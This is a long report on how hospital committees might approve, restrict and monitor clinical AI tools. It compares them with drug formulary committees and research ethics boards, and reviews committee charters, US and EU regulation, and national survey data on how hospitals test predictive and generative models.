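# How hospital review committees should vet and monitor clinical AI: lessons from drug formulary committees and research ethics boards

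## What drug formulary committees, research ethics boards and AI committees do

A hospital review committee is a standing group of clinicians and other staff that decides which drugs, studies or tools the hospital allows for its patients, and on what terms. The formulary committee, formally the pharmacy and therapeutics (P&T) committee, decides which drugs the hospital stocks and under what restrictions. The institutional review board (IRB), the US name for a research ethics board, must approve most research on people before it starts. More recently, some hospitals have set up artificial intelligence (AI) committees. This report uses that term for any body that approves, restricts, monitors or withdraws AI tools in patient care.

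Most clinical AI tools are either predictive or generative. A predictive model turns patient data into a risk score or a classification. A typical example is a sepsis alert, which warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection. A generative model writes text or carries out tasks in a record system, such as drafting a visit note or searching a chart and summarising it. Either kind can harm patients when it is wrong, so hospitals need a way to decide which tools to adopt and when to remove them. Formulary committees and research ethics boards have made similar decisions for decades.

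### A drug before the formulary committee

Formularies started as plain lists. Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues (2021), in the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System*, trace them to military drug lists from as early as the Revolutionary War. In 1965 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, made a formulary a condition of payment, and the body that accredits US hospitals began to require an active pharmacy and therapeutics (P&T) committee. Virtually every US hospital now has some form of formulary, according to *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making*, although some critics think formularies have drifted from choosing the best drugs towards containing costs.

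Suppose a cardiologist wants the hospital to stock a new anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. The cardiologist has to make the request. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend that the clinician complete the application without help from any company representative and disclose financial ties when submitting it. The *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter*, which governs the hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco, bars company representatives from requesting drugs. The cardiologist there must submit a form, a summary with supporting documents and the name of a champion for the proposal at least two weeks before the meeting. The chair and secretary can decline to take up the request, for example because the clinical evidence is too weak.

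A pharmacist then usually writes an evaluation of the drug for the committee. This document, often called a monograph, follows a standard format and must cite a source for each statement or label it as opinion. The guidelines give most weight to randomised trials and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials), and less to observational studies, case reports and expert opinion. They advise the utmost caution with dossiers prepared by the manufacturer. They set no fixed evidence threshold (the kind and amount of evidence a committee requires before approving a drug), so each committee sets its own for each drug.

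The monograph also compares the anticoagulant with the drugs the pharmacy already stocks. If the new drug is equally effective and safe, the committee compares costs, which should include giving the drug, laboratory monitoring and any longer hospital stay. If the new drug works better but costs more, the committee has a harder decision. A cost-effectiveness analysis would weigh the extra cost against the extra benefit, but committees seldom use one, partly because it needs strong data and partly because there is no standard for how much a given improvement is worth.

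Cleveland Clinic's *Keys to Developing a System-Wide Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee* describes how a large hospital system reviews a drug for its formulary. A panel of specialists, with one co-chair from the main campus and one from a regional hospital, reads the drug's monograph and makes a recommendation. The system-wide committee, which votes quarterly, then adds the drug, rejects it, or adds it with restrictions. The whole review takes about three to six months.

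UCSF Health's committee has 15 voting members and an unusual rule that a motion needs the approval of one-third of the committee, or five votes. Read literally, the rule means five members could carry a motion that the other ten oppose. It makes approval easier than a simple majority would whenever more than nine members vote. The damage such a vote could do is limited because the committee only makes recommendations to the hospital's Executive Medical Board.

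A committee can approve a drug with conditions. A hospital may let only oncologists order chemotherapy, or restrict drugs that paralyse the muscles to operating rooms and critical care. It may also require that a patient meet set criteria before the pharmacy dispenses a drug, such as having tried an older drug without success before receiving an anticoagulant. At UCSF Health, a restricted drug ordered outside its criteria counts as non-formulary, and the prescriber must give a valid reason. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend that every hospital allow such exceptions, for example for patients allergic to the listed drug, and that the committee review them for trends. After the committee decides, staff add the dose and restrictions to the electronic health record so that doctors see them when ordering the drug.

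The committee checks how a drug is being used about 6 to 12 months after adding it to the formulary. It also reviews whole classes of drugs at intervals and may remove a drug that offers no advantage over others in its class. A serious new safety concern can trigger an immediate, expedited review.

### A study before the IRB

IRBs developed in response to abuses in research. In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis for 40 years and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had proved effective. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) describes how the outcry over Tuskegee and other abuses led Congress to create a national commission in 1974. The commission's Belmont Report bases research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence (doing no harm and maximising benefit) and justice in who bears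 the burdens of research.

The Common Rule is the federal regulation that applies these principles. It covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees it for most medical research, and HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the procedure.

The review required for a study of a sepsis alert depends on what the researcher plans to do to patients. If she uses only existing records, notes nothing that could readily identify anyone and contacts nobody, the study can be exempt from the rule. A study that involves people more directly may qualify for expedited review if it fits a category on a list HHS publishes and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than the risks of daily life or a routine examination. The chair or one experienced member can approve an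 expedited study alone, but only the full board can reject it.

A researcher who wants to assign very ill patients to different treatments according to an AI alert should expect review by the full institutional review board (IRB). An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. More than half of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote yes. A 15-member board therefore needs five yes votes if the minimum of eight members attend, and eight if all 15 do. The formulary committee at UCSF Health needs five votes even when all its members attend.

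Before approving a study, the board must find that its design is sound and does not expose patients to needless risk. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to patients and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The selection of subjects must be fair. The researcher must seek and document informed consent unless the board grants a waiver. Where appropriate, the plan must also provide for safety monitoring and privacy.

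The board weighs only the risks and benefits of the research itself, not those of treatment that patients would receive anyway, and HHS instructs it to disregard the long-range effects of applying the results. A board that approves a trial of a sepsis alert has therefore not judged whether the hospital should adopt the alert. Its approval also covers only a particular plan. The researcher must report any proposed changes, including changes to the software, and wait for the board's agreement before making them, unless patients face an immediate hazard. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year.

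### Why a tool for routine care usually bypasses the IRB

Some hospitals have set up a separate committee for AI. *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022) describes one at the James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa, Florida, which reviews products for their effects, including those on human autonomy, well-being and safety. Its founders created it to overcome barriers to putting AI into clinical use, so its job is to help introduce AI tools as well as screen them. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the committee at UW Health, which oversees models related to clinical care, including those that predict length of stay or help manage beds. It doesn't oversee models with no clear link to care, such as one that predicts whether a bill will be paid.

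The IRB exists to protect patients from unproven interventions, but its authority is limited to research, which the law defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert to treat its own patients better is not doing research under this definition. Counting afterwards how often nurses respond to the alert does not change this, because HHS does not consider most quality improvement, the routine measuring and adjusting of care, to be research. UMSL (the University of Missouri–St. Louis) gives an example of probable non-research in which a group of hospitals adopts an application to reduce prescription errors and then checks the charts to see whether errors fell.

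The exclusion is narrower than it looks. In its guidance on quality improvement, HHS gives examples of activities that need no IRB, and each involves an established practice: a database that has already reduced radiation over-exposure, a procedure known to cut prescription errors, a widely accepted test of mental capacity. But HHS says a project may be research on human subjects if it introduces an untested intervention partly to improve care and partly to establish scientific evidence of how well it works. Whether the staff intend to publish does not determine whether the project is research. Even research on human subjects needs an IRB only if it is not exempt and either HHS funds it or the institution's agreement with the government covers it.

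This means a hospital can switch on an unproven alert in every ward without going to the IRB, if it calls this care and looks only at its own response times. A hospital that switches on the same alert in half of its wards to learn, for everyone's benefit, whether it saves lives must go to the IRB. The Belmont commission saw this difficulty in the 1970s. As White recounts, it held that a new or untested treatment is not research merely because it is experimental, but urged doctors to study such treatments formally in due course.

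White also describes an older and grimmer case. In Lübeck in 1929 and 1930, doctors gave 251 newborns an oral tuberculosis vaccine, and 72 of them died of tuberculosis. The vaccine's developer, Albert Calmette, had persuaded a court that it was routine treatment and no longer an experiment, which removed the duty to tell parents about the risks. A sepsis alert is unlikely to do that much harm in a single ward, but calling software "routine" can likewise exempt it from the rules for experiments before anyone has shown that it is safe.

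### What a regulator's clearance leaves open

Regulatory approval also doesn't settle whether a hospital should adopt a product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market a product for a stated use. After the FDA approves the anticoagulant, the cardiologist must still persuade the committee that this hospital needs it. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) describe an FDA framework that sorts medical software by how much its output counts in a decision and how serious the patient's condition is, and places heavier demands on riskier products. They hold that each hospital must still check that a tool suits its own patients and keep monitoring its performance.

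Local validation means checking a tool on the hospital's own patients and data, before or during use. In a silent trial, for example, the tool runs on live data but clinicians cannot see its output, so staff can measure its accuracy without affecting care. UW Health makes validation on its own data a guiding principle, but its committee does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is well characterised, as with software that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. This is sensible for a committee with limited time, but it becomes less safe the more the hospital's patients and cameras differ from those in the studies behind the approval.

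Drawing on work at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, Hashimoto and colleagues warn that many AI tools may fall outside the FDA's scope. They add that no regulator has authorised general-purpose commercial language models as clinical decision support. A hospital that adopts such a tool for patient care may be its only reviewer. Formulary committees face a smaller version of this problem. Ciccarello and colleagues note that a hospital may need special policies for agents the FDA has not approved, such as herbal supplements.

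### How to measure a predictive model

A committee needs a few measures to test a sepsis alert. A hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, can illustrate them.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Staff would examine about two flagged patients for every case they find.

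At a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, an alert with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 16 of the 20, and also 98 of the other 980. Its positive predictive value would drop to 14% (16 of 114) with no change in the software, and staff would examine about seven patients per case detected. This is a large part of why UW Health looks at the alarm rate and the ratio of work-ups to detections alongside the usual statistics.

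All of these figures depend on the score at which the alert goes off, unlike AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Vendors can quote it as a single number, but it describes only how well the model ranks patients. If a model doubled every risk it reported, say from 10% to 20%, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but calibration, the closeness of predicted risks to observed rates, would worsen. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have sepsis, but only ten would. A doctor who gives antibiotics above a certain risk would then treat too many people.

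A hospital-wide average can also hide a model's poor performance in one group of patients. *Algor-ethics*, a paper on AI in critical care (Montomoli, Bitondo and colleagues, 2024), recommends audits that test performance in subgroups of patients by several measures.

Generative models fit the table poorly. A tool that summarises charts produces no alerts to count, and a summary can contain one invented statement among nineteen correct ones. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a pre-surgery summary that wrongly lists a history of heart arrhythmia. They advise hospitals to vet the type of error a tool makes as well as the rate, since language models' errors can be worded with great confidence and be harder to predict than people's.

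### The "AI formulary" and where the comparison fails

*The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte, 2020) proposed that health systems set up "algorithmic stewardship" programmes to see that AI tools are safe, effective and fair across diverse groups of patients. It modelled these programmes on antibiotic stewardship committees, which supervise how doctors use antibiotics, rather than on the committees that choose which drugs to stock. The comparison therefore emphasises what happens after a tool is in use. The paper's abstract counts simple rule-based algorithms, as well as complex AI, among the tools available for clinical use. This breadth is useful because a crude scoring rule can also misdirect care.

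Hashimoto and colleagues propose an "institutional AI formulary", modelled on the drug formulary, in which a chief health AI officer would vet new models, manage existing ones, monitor their performance and phase out those that perform poorly. Someone at the bedside would check that clinicians use the tools properly, much as clinical pharmacists oversee prescribing on the wards.

Much of this carries over to AI. A clinician rather than a vendor can request the tool, and the committee can ask what it adds to current practice. Restrictions carry over especially well. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a surgeon who applies a risk score validated for planned hernia repair to an emergency trauma patient, and a doctor who uses a tool trained on Crohn's disease for ulcerative colitis, a related but distinct illness. In either case, a formulary committee would limit the product to the patients for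 whom evidence exists and build the limit into the order screen.

Formulary committees rely mainly on published results, but these are less informative about predictive models than about drugs, so committees reviewing AI also need local validation. An anticoagulant is the same molecule in every hospital. Its effects vary between patients, which is why formulary committees also use local data, but a good trial elsewhere is usually a fair guide. A predictive model depends on the data that a particular hospital records and the patients it admits. For example, Montomoli and colleagues describe a model for acute kidney injury whose training data come mostly from patients with poor blood flow to the kidneys. It might fail in patients whose injury lies within the kidney itself.

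A tool's performance can also change after approval because of drift, which is a change in patients, practice, data or software. Montomoli and colleagues point out that the tool may itself cause drift by changing the practice it was built to predict. They also cite an experiment in which physicians diagnosed less accurately when they received inaccurate advice, and those with more expertise were better at recognizing that the advice was poor. The same alert may therefore work well in a ward with experienced staff and badly in a ward without them. Drugs also depend on good prescribing, but a tablet's action no longer depends on clinicians' judgment once the patient has swallowed it.

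The pharmacy also helps enforce a formulary, because a drug it does not stock is hard to give. An AI committee can control what the hospital installs in its record system, but it has much less control over what a clinician opens on a phone. Hashimoto and colleagues worry, for example, about a surgeon asking a general-purpose chatbot for a chemotherapy dose.

The biggest difference is that software changes while keeping its name. Under the FDA framework that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, a company can file a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how it will modify a model, and then make those modifications without a new submission for each. The version in use may therefore not be the one the committee approved. Formulary committees don't need to review a generic that the FDA has found bioequivalent, but they do need to review a biosimilar, which is a close but not identical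 copy of a biological drug. Hospitals have no comparable test of equivalence for two versions of a sepsis model. The IRB's procedure fits better here. The applicant reports a proposed change before making it, one experienced reviewer can approve a minor change, and a larger one goes back to the full board.

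## Charters, laws and surveys of hospital AI committees

UW Health in Wisconsin and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, have both published rules for their AI committees. The rules set out which tools each committee reviews, who takes part, and which checks a tool must pass before clinicians use it. The rules don't show whether staff follow them, and national surveys offer some evidence of this but rely on hospitals' own reports.

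### Two committees on paper

UW Health started using AI tools before it had an AI committee. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes how a separate working group of clinicians, data scientists and IT staff examined each of the first models. These groups knew their own models well, but nobody oversaw all the models or held them to one standard. UW Health therefore placed a single committee above the groups, which became its sub-committees. The members include staff from the office for diversity, equity and inclusion and a law professor with expertise in ethics. The committee reports to clinical and informatics leaders in the university and the health system.

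A person requesting a new model answers the basic questions on a form before meeting the committee. If the committee takes up the request, it appoints a sub-committee with the relevant expertise to complete the form, which is required for approval. After launch, the sub-committee continues to review the model's performance at intervals suited to the tool. Models that predate the committee go through a shortened process. The committee also works with the IRB to ensure that every AI project falls under one body or the other, which makes it less likely that an untested tool will go unreviewed because the hospital classifies it as care rather than research.

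The committee's scope excludes non-clinical models and can also exclude AI inside some FDA-approved devices that the hospital cannot modify. This device exemption could cover many products. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. UW Health also acknowledges that the committee may not know about AI that a vendor builds into a larger product and does not market as an algorithm.

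By 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments and two retirements, and had stopped one model before it reached clinical use. UW Health cites the retirements, and cases in which a better model replaced an older one, as proof that its monitoring works. The replacements show that someone compared the old and new models. The retirements show less, because UW Health uses that word only for models that still work but that the hospital no longer needs. Neither shows whether the sub-committees would notice a model that had begun to fail.

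Michigan Medicine's committee has a wider scope, covering AI for hospital operations as well as patient care. Under its *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, every request goes first to the co-chairs, who meet the requester, check that the hospital does not already own something similar, and find out whether clean data exist for testing. The committee then decides whether the model should run in the background, in effect a silent trial. After six months it decides whether the model is suitable for clinical use. To earn an endorsement, a tool must meet a demonstrated need, have an executive sponsor and a technical owner, be well documented and not introduce bias.

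The committee meets monthly for 90 minutes. Nine departments have votes, including nursing, radiology, ethics and IT. A decision requires at least six departments to be present and every voting member in the room to agree. A single member can therefore block a tool, whereas a minority of UCSF Health's formulary committee can approve a drug. This protection is weakened because up to three departments, possibly including ethics, can be absent. Pharmacists and researchers take part without a vote. Lawyers, compliance staff and the patient experience office attend as guests when needed, and patients have no seat of their own.

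The charter lets the committee endorse a tool or defer it, but not finally reject it. The committee's power comes mainly from the IT department, which looks to it for guidance before committing staff and money to a tool. The committee therefore has strong control over software that someone must install, but less over software that arrives in a vendor's update or that staff can set up themselves. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on software that clinicians build with AI, notes that in March 2026 Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, announced a product that lets anyone on a health system's staff configure AI agents without writing code. A committee that waits for requests might never hear of such an agent unless the hospital restricts who can build one.

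Michigan Medicine's charter has no schedule for monitoring a tool after launch, no procedure for withdrawing one and no rule on conflicts of interest. The hospital may handle these matters under other policies. But a committee that copied the charter would have a careful process for admitting AI tools but no written procedure for removing them. Formulary committees, by contrast, commonly review a drug within a year of adding it.

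### What the law requires and what hospitals adopt voluntarily

A hospital does not have to follow either of these models. Its legal duties are narrower, and in the United States they come from several sources.

Hospitals' most direct federal duty on AI comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 HHS rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers simple scoring charts as well as AI. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

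The duty to look for such tools does not cover every biased model, because a model can treat groups unequally without using any of these traits. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how sick they were. The algorithm wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than white patients. A committee that checked only whether race was among the model's inputs would have missed this bias.

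The main federal transparency rule, HTI-1, applies to the companies that sell record software. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide for hospital governance teams, explains that the 2024 rule set transparency requirements for AI and predictive models inside certified electronic health records. The rule lets hospitals see more about what they are buying, though this benefit may shrink. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that in December 2025 the government's health IT office proposed dropping the requirement for a "model card", a structured summary of what a model does and how its developers built and tested it.

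Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, advises health system leaders on how to govern AI while federal requirements narrow. The article includes sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool's fairness before purchase. Contracts are a sensible fallback because a vendor's promise to disclose test results remains enforceable if the federal rule disappears. Large systems can probably bargain for such terms more easily than a small rural hospital. A committee should also ask the hospital's lawyers to confirm the current wording of the federal rules, since they are changing.

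State laws add duties that vary, and several concern what patients must be told. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to include a disclaimer in clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Neither disclosure rule requires the AI tool to be tested for accuracy.

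None of these federal and state rules requires a hospital to have an AI committee, whereas regulators or accreditors require IRBs and formulary committees.

Accreditors have begun to set voluntary standards for AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most large US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. Hussein and colleagues say the guidance calls for governance teams from several disciplines, stricter management of riskier tools, openness with patients and continuous monitoring. The Joint Commission launched an AI certification in June 2026, according to *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026). URAC, another accreditor, has offered accreditation for health care AI since 2025, with separate tracks for developers and users.

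Hospitals that seek these certificates may already have good committees, so a certificate could identify careful hospitals even if certification did not change how they work. Voluntary standards can still gain force over time. Medicare and the hospitals' accreditor turned the formulary committee from a common practice into an expectation, and they could do the same for AI committees.

European hospitals face much broader duties. Under the EU AI Act, most clinical AI tools are likely to count as high-risk, and a hospital that uses them is a "deployer" with obligations of its own. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, list them. The hospital must:

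- use the tool according to its instructions;
- give competent, trained staff the authority to oversee it;
- make sure that the input data are representative;
- monitor the tool, keep its logs and report serious incidents.

In many cases it must also assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever applies under the Act.

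Dennstädt and colleagues expected these duties to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. The extra time matters because only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU-commissioned study felt ready for the Act. A committee with a charter like Michigan Medicine's would need to add rules on monitoring, logs and incidents to meet these duties.

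### What US hospitals report doing

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology each year, with funding from the federal health IT office. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive models that displayed their results in the record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Hospitals that used models also stated what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

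Among hospitals that used models, 82% had evaluated at least one for accuracy, 74% had evaluated at least one for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least one after launch. The figures fall to 71%, 57% and 58% for hospitals that had done so for most or all of their models. These lower figures are the fairer comparison with UW Health's rules, which require local validation of every model the committee oversees.

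At many of the remaining hospitals, the respondent did not know whether the models had been evaluated. About 15% of users gave that answer for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring after launch. By subtraction, only about 3% to 5% of users said that they had evaluated none of their models. The association asks the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, to answer the survey. If that person does not know whether anyone has checked the models for bias, the hospital probably lacks a usable record of its reviews, even if someone did them.

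Even a confident "yes" is little evidence of a good test. The question lists sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, but doesn't specify how many patients the test must include, how recent it must be or what counts as a pass. A hospital that checked a sepsis alert on 200 patients five years ago could truthfully answer "yes", and so could one that ran a six-month silent trial last spring. The question also allows data from anywhere in the health system, so a small hospital can answer "yes" because its parent tested the model at a large city hospital with different patients.

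Among hospitals that used AI, the share that evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that did so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The share that evaluated any models hardly changed, so hospitals that already did some testing seem to have extended it to more of their tools.

#### Why a different figure is better known

Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, 61% tested them for accuracy and only 44% tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Their study used answers from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works.

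Chang and colleagues drew on the same survey year and found that 73% of users had tested at least a few models for bias. They also found that 44% of hospitals had tested most or all models, which matches Nong's figure, so Nong's 44% almost certainly describes consistent testing. It does not show that more than half of hospitals never test for bias.

#### Differences by resources

Testing varies greatly by type of hospital, as shown in the table of 2024 results from Chang and colleagues. The three columns on the right cover only hospitals that use predictive models, and their values match the overall rates for evaluating most or all models.

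| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Evaluates accuracy | Evaluates bias | Evaluates or monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
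| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another record vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals are less than half as likely as system hospitals to use predictive models, and those that do are half as likely to test most of them for bias. Money also seems to matter. In Nong's study, hospitals with high operating margins reported more local testing, as did those that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A hospital that builds a model already employs people who know how to test it, while one that uses a model supplied with its record system may not.

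For-profit hospitals reported almost the same high rate for all three activities, but these rates are hard to interpret because many of the hospitals belong to large chains. A chain that evaluates models centrally may give the same answer for all its hospitals. It would be good news if the central team examined results at each site, but the survey data don't show whether it did that or ran a single test at headquarters.

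#### Who is responsible

In 2024, 66% of hospitals that used predictive models had a committee or task force specifically for those models. Department leaders were accountable for evaluating the models at 60% of these hospitals, a clinical decision support committee at 56%, and a senior executive at 55%. These shares overlap because 74% of the hospitals named more than one accountable party, and a quarter named four.

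Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. In a bank, however, each group has a distinct job. In a hospital with four accountable parties, all four may check a model, or each may assume another is doing the work. The survey did not establish who could switch a model off, which would help show which of these is happening.

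#### How far to trust the answers

Of the hospitals surveyed, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. To correct for differences such as size and region, analysts gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often. This weighting does not correct for diligence, and hospitals with well-run AI programmes may be more willing to answer questions about them. If hospitals that did not respond were half as likely as respondents to have tested most of their models for bias, the national figure would be about 43% instead of 57%.

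Respondents can also count only the models they know about. UW Health admits that its committee may miss AI built into larger products, and few hospitals are likely to have a better inventory. A chief information officer could honestly report that the hospital tests all its models while several untested ones run inside other software. Doctors' own use of AI is even harder to see. Garewal describes the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of 1,692 physicians, which found that this use had more than doubled in three years. Hospitals may have approved only some of the AI those doctors use.

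A separate survey, which the Healthcare Financial Management Association conducted among its members in the second quarter of 2025, suggests that having some AI governance process is much more common than having a developed one. Of the health system finance leaders who responded, 70% had some process, but only 18% of systems reported a mature AI programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Most of those with mature programmes had more than $1 billion in annual patient revenue, and only half said they had enough resources. Finance leaders are not the best source on patient safety, but their answers fit the pattern in the federal data.

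#### Generative models

The national survey questions on local testing covered predictive models, but use of generative models has grown fastest. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note.

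Richwine and colleagues' figure for hospitals using predictive models, which appears as both 66% and 69%, is probably lower than Chang and colleagues' 71% for 2024 because of a change in counting rather than a fall in use. Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that did not know whether they used predictive models, whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users.

In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the 2024 survey to examine whether hospitals that checked their predictive models carefully also adopted generative AI first. They counted three practices: testing most or all predictive models for accuracy, testing them for bias, and monitoring them after launch. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI and 40% planned to start within a year. Of those that did only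 one, 61% already used it and 18% planned to start within a year.

Careful hospitals may take longer to approve a new kind of tool, but 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three also had generative AI in their record systems. These hospitals had adopted generative AI before they had a consistent routine for evaluating predictive models, which are easier to evaluate. Everson and colleagues think skill in validating predictive models probably helps with generative ones, though they note that methods for checking generative tools are still emerging.

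### Interviews and reviews of governance

Interviews can show how decisions get made, which a tick-box survey cannot. For *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2023), Kim, Boag and colleagues interviewed 89 professionals in health care and related fields. They mapped eight decision points in the life of an AI tool, from choosing the problem to updating or retiring the product. The study is useful as history, since it predates the rapid spread of generative AI in hospitals. It also drew on major health systems, so its map describes organisations with far more staff than most.

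Even academic medical centres differ in how formally they evaluate AI. Hussein and colleagues cite interviews that found three patterns of governance at these centres: well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. "Interpersonal" presumably means that evaluation depends more on particular people than on a fixed procedure. This may work until those people leave. A centre with this arrangement could also answer "yes" in the national survey, because someone did test the model.

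Hussein and colleagues reviewed published frameworks for governing AI in health care from 2019 to 2024. Their abstract gives the number as 35, but the search they describe yielded 29 articles. They sorted the recommendations into seven areas: organisational structure, defining the problem, developing the algorithm, choosing outside products, local validation, deployment, and monitoring. Only seven articles covered at least six of these areas. Organisational structure and choosing outside products received less coverage than building and monitoring models. This gap is a problem for hospital committees, since 80% of hospitals with predictive models get some of them from the company that supplies their record system.

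Most of the frameworks also assume the resources of a large academic health system. Hussein and colleagues therefore propose a five-level scale, from ad hoc arrangements to leading practice, so that a small hospital can choose a realistic next step. This is more practical for a 25-bed hospital than adopting a university hospital's procedures. But the levels summarise expert recommendations, so a higher score is not evidence that a hospital's patients are safer.

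In November 2026, Yesil (2026) wrote in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI had found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. The article doesn't give the review's title, authors or journal, and no matching publication has been found. Committees should not cite the figure until someone identifies the review, because nobody can check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

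Even if the figure were right, it would not establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", because a study can omit oversight that exists. Researchers who write up a new model usually concentrate on its performance, and many publish before the hospital has had time to monitor it for long. UW Health's sub-committees are a documented counterexample, since they continue to meet after launch. It remains plausible that published deployment studies rarely describe who monitors the software after launch, and this would be worth confirming from an identifiable source.

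## Recordings and observation of committee meetings

Charters and surveys don't show what committee members discuss when they review a drug or a study. A few research teams have recorded or sat in on meetings of formulary committees and IRBs. They found that members often spent little time on important questions about harm, or never raised them.

### Three formulary committees over one year

Schiff, Tripathi and colleagues (2019) recorded three formulary committees for a year for *Drug formulary decision-making*. The committees discussed 24 new drugs at 26 meetings. The researchers transcribed these discussions, divided them into 1,093 segments, and labelled each segment by topic. They used constant comparison, a method in which coders check new passages against those already labelled and adjust the labels to fit. The labels fell into seven categories: need, efficacy and indications, safety,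 potential for misuse, cost, the committee's own decision-making, and the practical work of using the drug in that hospital.

The committees spent the most time discussing efficacy, followed by need, practical matters and cost, with some variation between sites. All three spent roughly half as much time on safety as on efficacy, and substantially more time on practical matters than on safety. The discussions followed no systematic or reproducible approach. Topics varied from drug to drug, and members sometimes pursued tangents.

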